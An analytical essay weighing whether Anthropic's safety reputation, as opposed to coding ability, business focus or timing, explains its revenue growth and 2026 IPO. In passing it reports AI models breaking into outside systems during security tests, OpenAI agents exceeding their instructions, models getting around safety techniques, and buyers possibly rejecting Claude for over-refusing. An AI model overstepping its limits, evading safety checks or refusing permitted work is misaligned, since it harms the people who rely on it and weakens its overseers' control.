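Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion the following February. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17, as AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026) reported.

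Xinhua reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the $80 billion loss in the first half came from revaluing notes as the company's share value rose. The operating results are more informative and add up to a loss of about $1.3 billion over the nine months. A single $2 billion charge for a donation-matching programme more than accounts for that loss. For now, the claim that safety pays can only mean that safety brought in revenue, not that it produced a profit.

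### Safety in the prospectus

A company must file a prospectus, the Form S-1, before selling shares to the public in the United States. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. The duty to balance safety against profit suggests that the company expects the two may sometimes conflict.

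Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights Anthropic's warnings to investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

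In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that a dispute with the American government over its safety limits could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

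The direct loss seems small. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) mentions a two-year, $200 million agreement with the department. Losing all of it would cost Anthropic $100 million a year, and the company took in $33 billion in nine months. The indirect loss could be much larger, but the warning doesn't include an estimate.

A prospectus is a poor measure of any of this. Lawyers include remote risks because shareholders can sue if the company leaves out an important one, so a long list doesn't mean the dangers are likely. Mowshowitz, by contrast, suspects that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look more like a normal company.

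### The claim in five parts

"Anthropic grew because it is safe" could mean almost anything. Here is a version that evidence could contradict:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | Anthropic's public safety commitments, as buyers understood them before they chose a supplier |
| Outcome | Revenue, minus the cost of the safety work and of the sales it prevented |
| For whom | Anthropic, when it sells to businesses |
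| Period | January 2025 to September 2026 |
| Compared with | The same company with equally capable models, prices and partners, but an ordinary reputation for safety |

The last entry, the counterfactual, makes the claim hard to test because no rival resembles Anthropic in everything except its reputation for safety.

### What the company and its customers say

Much of the support comes from Anthropic's own executives, and some of their statements are weaker than they first appear. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and that the company had "managed to do this while deploying AI thoughtfully and responsibly". "While" means only that growth and caution happened together. He also said in the same statement that Anthropic gave up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese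 control.

Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. This is plausible, but it doesn't separate safety from product quality. A model that follows instructions and rarely invents facts is both safer and a better product, so a customer may buy it for its accuracy without ever having thought about safety.

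The best testimony from a buyer is still the Salesforce executive's account of customers who thought Claude was more secure. Kahn adds that independent safety tests support their belief. But the account is second-hand, and TIME discloses that Salesforce, a customer of Anthropic, is also an investor in it.

Kahn's article also describes why four other large companies chose Claude. The code it wrote impressed Figma. Microsoft found it better with spreadsheets and presentations. IBM liked how it handled old programming languages, and Novo Nordisk wanted to prepare the paperwork for clinical trials faster. So one of the five companies named security, and the other four named what Claude could do. A journalist chose these five, so the proportion means little, and a buyer can have several reasons. Still, if safety were the main reason to buy Claude, it would be odd for most of these customers to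 give other reasons.

### Other reasons Anthropic might have grown

If coding ability were the main cause, revenue should have risen sharply when Anthropic's coding products came out, and growth should have slowed when rivals caught up. The record fits both predictions fairly well. Claude Code, a tool for software developers, came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's revenue grew almost twelvefold that year. inter.capital cites surveys in which Claude has 42% to 54% of businesses' coding work, against roughly 21% for OpenAI. Growth slowed in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz writes that users disliked several of Anthropic's new models at the time and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

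Claude Code alone can't account for all of Anthropic's growth. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, when Anthropic's total was approaching $10 billion. But firms such as Figma also pay to use Claude's coding ability in their own products, so coding's full share of revenue must be higher.

Anthropic already had a reputation for safety in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million. That reputation hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so it can't explain on its own why sales rose sharply in 2025. It could have helped win customers once the product was good enough.

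Another awkward number is net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier. Rijo reports about 900% in September 2026, so customers from the previous year were spending nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue had grown 12.3-fold. If the two figures cover the same customers and period, the share of growth that came from existing customers was roughly

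(9 − 1) / (12.3 − 1) ≈ 71%

A reputation for safety should matter most when a firm chooses its AI supplier. If the firm later spends nine times as much, that is probably because the product is useful. Trust might still contribute to the increase, since a bank that is comfortable with a model may let more departments use it.

If Anthropic grew because it focused on business customers, it should do much better with companies than with the public, and it does. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts the business share of its sales at 80%. Other developers with the same focus should also have grown quickly, but nobody seems to have checked carefully. Cohere, a Canadian developer that has sold mainly to businesses, would be a natural comparison. The focus isn't entirely separate from safety, though. Amodei told Kahn that companies which sell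 to consumers tend to depend on advertising and so have a reason to make their products addictive.

Computing capacity looks more like a limit on growth than a cause of it. If it were the main cause, the developers with the most capacity should have grown fastest, but Daniela Amodei described Anthropic to Kahn as a comparatively minor player in computing. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5 billion on computing power at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A company does that when it has more demand than it can serve, so the extra capacity let Anthropic serve more customers but doesn't explain why they wanted its products.

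Funding is an even weaker explanation. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Unspent money can't have paid for past growth, although it may have persuaded suppliers to sign long contracts. Amazon's investment could be an exception, because Amazon also sold Claude through its cloud-computing service, the largest in the world. If that was the main reason for Anthropic's growth, the growth should be concentrated among Amazon's cloud customers, which the two companies could check in their records.

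The remaining explanation is timing. Businesses began to spend heavily on AI in 2025, and a growing market would have increased any competent developer's sales. This explains why Anthropic grew in 2025 and not in 2022, but not why it did better than its rivals. OpenAI had the same growing market and a much more famous product, yet figures that the two companies gave investors in the summer of 2025 show Anthropic ahead in sales to firms that build on their models, by $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion.

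Of these explanations, coding ability fits the dates best. But it may not compete with safety as an explanation, because safety could have helped produce it. Seven more OpenAI employees followed the founders to Anthropic soon after it opened, and some of its earliest money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whom TIME links to a movement that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously early on. If a commitment to safety attracted the people who later built the best coding model, then safety helped Anthropic grow through recruitment rather than through customers. Comparing Anthropic only with developers whose models code equally well would hide that benefit, just as controlling for regulated customers hides the benefit of testing that wins them.

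Anthropic could investigate whether its reputation for safety helps it recruit by asking researchers who had offers from several developers why they accepted or declined its offer. Even a clear answer would be of limited use to other firms, because the first developer to make safety its main cause could recruit nearly everyone who cared about it, and most of those people would already be employed when later developers tried the same approach.

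### Buyers who chose something else

A fair test includes comparisons that could go against the claim, and the most obvious is how many people use each chatbot. EMARKETER forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in a typical week of 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. If a reputation for safety generally attracted users, Claude's audience should be more than about a fifth the size of ChatGPT's.

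One reply is that ordinary users can't judge safety and don't bear the losses when it is missing, while a bank does, which is why the five-part claim covers only businesses. The other is that Anthropic's decision to keep testing Claude after it was ready may explain part of the gap in audience, because ChatGPT became famous during those months. Any account of whether safety paid off would have to subtract that loss from the benefits. Nobody knows how large the loss is, because Google also launched after ChatGPT and still has a huge audience.

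A second comparison, based on businesses, applies even to the narrower claim. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies, large and small, were adopting Chinese models that anyone can download. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Cursor had relied heavily on Claude, and when its maker raised prices in 2025, it partly blamed Anthropic.

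The chairs consider these models a security risk and want to restrict them, so they had a reason to stress how widely the models have spread. But if they are right, many businesses will accept a supplier that Congress regards as unsafe for a lower price. That doesn't refute the claim about Anthropic, because a company might use a cheap Chinese model to sort its email and Claude to handle customers' medical records. A researcher would need each company's spending by task to find out whether companies divide their work this way. If they paid extra for Claude only where a mistake would be serious, that would be much better evidence for a safety premium than Anthropic's total revenue, though they might still be paying for accuracy.

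### Sales after the break-ins

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Because Anthropic markets itself as trustworthy, these disclosures look like a useful way to check whether customers bought Claude for its safety. If they did, some of them should have left afterwards.

Revenue rose by 47% in that quarter, after rising by 144% in the quarter before. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Someone who wanted to show that the disclosures hurt could cite only these figures.

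But the slowdown has too many possible causes. Besides the unpopular models and stronger competition, Mowshowitz mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from one model, and claims that usage dips in the summer. Growth rates also tend to fall as a company gets bigger. The first disclosure came at the end of July, a third of the way through the quarter, and customers with yearly contracts could not have left immediately.

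Demand could even have fallen without affecting sales. Anthropic was short of computing power, as the $5 billion bill suggests. Suppose it could serve 100 customers and 130 wanted to buy. If the disclosures drove away 20 of them, the remaining 110 would still be more than it could serve, and its revenue would not change. The drop would appear only as a shorter queue, which outsiders couldn't see because companies don't publish that figure.

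Comparing Anthropic with its rivals is no more conclusive. OpenAI disclosed in September that its own agents had exceeded their instructions, so a worried customer had no obviously safer alternative. Some buyers may also have thought better of Anthropic for reporting its failures. An event study of the share price is impossible because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November.

The quarterly figures rule out a mass departure of customers, but little else. A better test would use the dates on which customers signed or cancelled contracts, which Anthropic has. If banks and hospitals became slower to sign in the weeks after each disclosure, while software start-ups kept signing at the same pace, safety probably mattered to the banks and hospitals.

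### One chance in five

Suppose that there are five leading developers, that one of them is best known for safety, and that safety has no effect on growth. One of the five must still grow fastest. The chance that it is the one known for safety is

1 / 5 = 20%

A researcher testing a new drug would not accept a result that luck produces one time in five. Bringing the chance down to the usual 5% would require at least 20 developers. Following the same five developers for longer doesn't help much, because a developer that leads in one year has the customers, staff and money to lead in the next.

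The observation is still some evidence for the claim. If safety did help, the developer known for it might come first half the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, and someone who began with 50% confidence in the claim should move to about 71%.

Even that is too generous, because it assumes that people had settled on safety as the thing to watch before they knew who had won. Each of the five developers is well known for something, such as having the most famous chatbot, having the most computers or giving its models away. Whichever had grown fastest, somebody would have written an article crediting its speciality. The chance of finding a winner with a distinctive quality is close to 100% whatever the true cause, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Clark deserves some credit for naming safety in 2024, before most of the growth, but he was speaking for the company,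 and its founders were unlikely to predict that their own strategy would fail.

Whether Anthropic grew "fastest" also depends on the measure. It added about $4.2 billion of revenue in 2025 to a base of $386 million, which is growth of almost 1,100%. The same increase would be 42% growth for a developer that already had $10 billion in sales. Small companies tend to be at both the top and the bottom of rankings by percentage growth.

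The share offering doesn't provide separate confirmation either. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) calls Anthropic the first major AI lab to go public. Without another listed major AI lab for comparison, nobody can say whether investors paid extra for safety or just paid for the revenue.

### Reputation, practice and results

Anthropic's safety could mean what buyers believe about the company, what the company does, or how much harm its models cause. Any of these can change without the others, and sales figures can reflect only what buyers know or believe.

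*Two Anthropics* cites a report that in early 2026 Anthropic replaced its flagship safety pledge with a non-binding framework, which the company said "can and will change". If the pledge had been winning customers, the company should have lost some by weakening it. Revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Perhaps few buyers noticed, or the pledge never mattered to them, or the company kept doing the same safety work under the looser framework.

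Anthropic's record on AI regulation is also more mixed than its image. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that the company opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the far weaker SB 53 a year later. There can be good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but a customer who thinks of Anthropic as the company that wants regulation is relying on a simplified picture.

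OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's. If the three companies' written policies are similar, they can't explain why one company grew faster. The difference would have to come from how seriously each company applies its policy, which is hard for outsiders to observe, or from what customers believe about each company.

As evidence of results, the break-ins count against Anthropic and the independent safety tests that Kahn mentions count in its favour. We can't learn much from either about how often Claude harms somebody in ordinary use.

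The distinction matters to any firm that hopes to copy Anthropic. A developer could hire a testing team within months and still lack Anthropic's five years of press coverage as the cautious company. If customers were paying for the reputation, that developer would pay for testing but get little of the revenue. Growth may also have improved the reputation, through the halo effect.

### A grade, and how to raise it

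The claim that Anthropic's reputation for safety increased its revenue gets Level 2 (selected cases) on the six-level scale. The executives' statements alone would be Level 1, but the Salesforce account raises the grade. The revenue figures come from a legal filing and are much more reliable than a survey, but they don't show why Anthropic grew.

The opposite claim, that safety will hold Anthropic back, is no better supported. *Two Anthropics* describes this as the most likely outcome and cites the company's legal fight with the Pentagon and its public quarrels with powerful people. Those are selected cases too, and revenue kept rising through all of them.

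Records of lost bids would improve the evidence most. When a large company chooses an AI supplier, it often scores the candidates on criteria such as ability, price and security. Suppose a researcher obtains the scorecards from 200 contests, of which Anthropic won 120, and recalculates the totals without the safety scores. If Anthropic would then have won only 108, safety decided 12 contests, worth $6 million in revenue at $500,000 a contract.

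The researcher then has to look for lost bids, because a file of only Anthropic's wins would show the customers safety attracted but none of those it put off. If five buyers turned Claude down because it refused too many requests or a new model came late, that takes off $2.5 million and leaves $3.5 million to cover the cost of the safety work.

The oldest scorecards would be the most valuable. In 2023, Anthropic was still small, with tens of millions of dollars in sales, so its commercial success could not yet have influenced anyone's opinion of its safety. A researcher should look for every company that considered Claude that year, including those that chose OpenAI and never came back. Dated scores from a complete list of these companies would reach Level 4.

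Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for approximately 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8 billion. Someone at each of those companies knows why it chose Claude, and probably has the emails from the time. Interviewing those five people could explain a quarter of the revenue, though it would not prove anything about the other customers.
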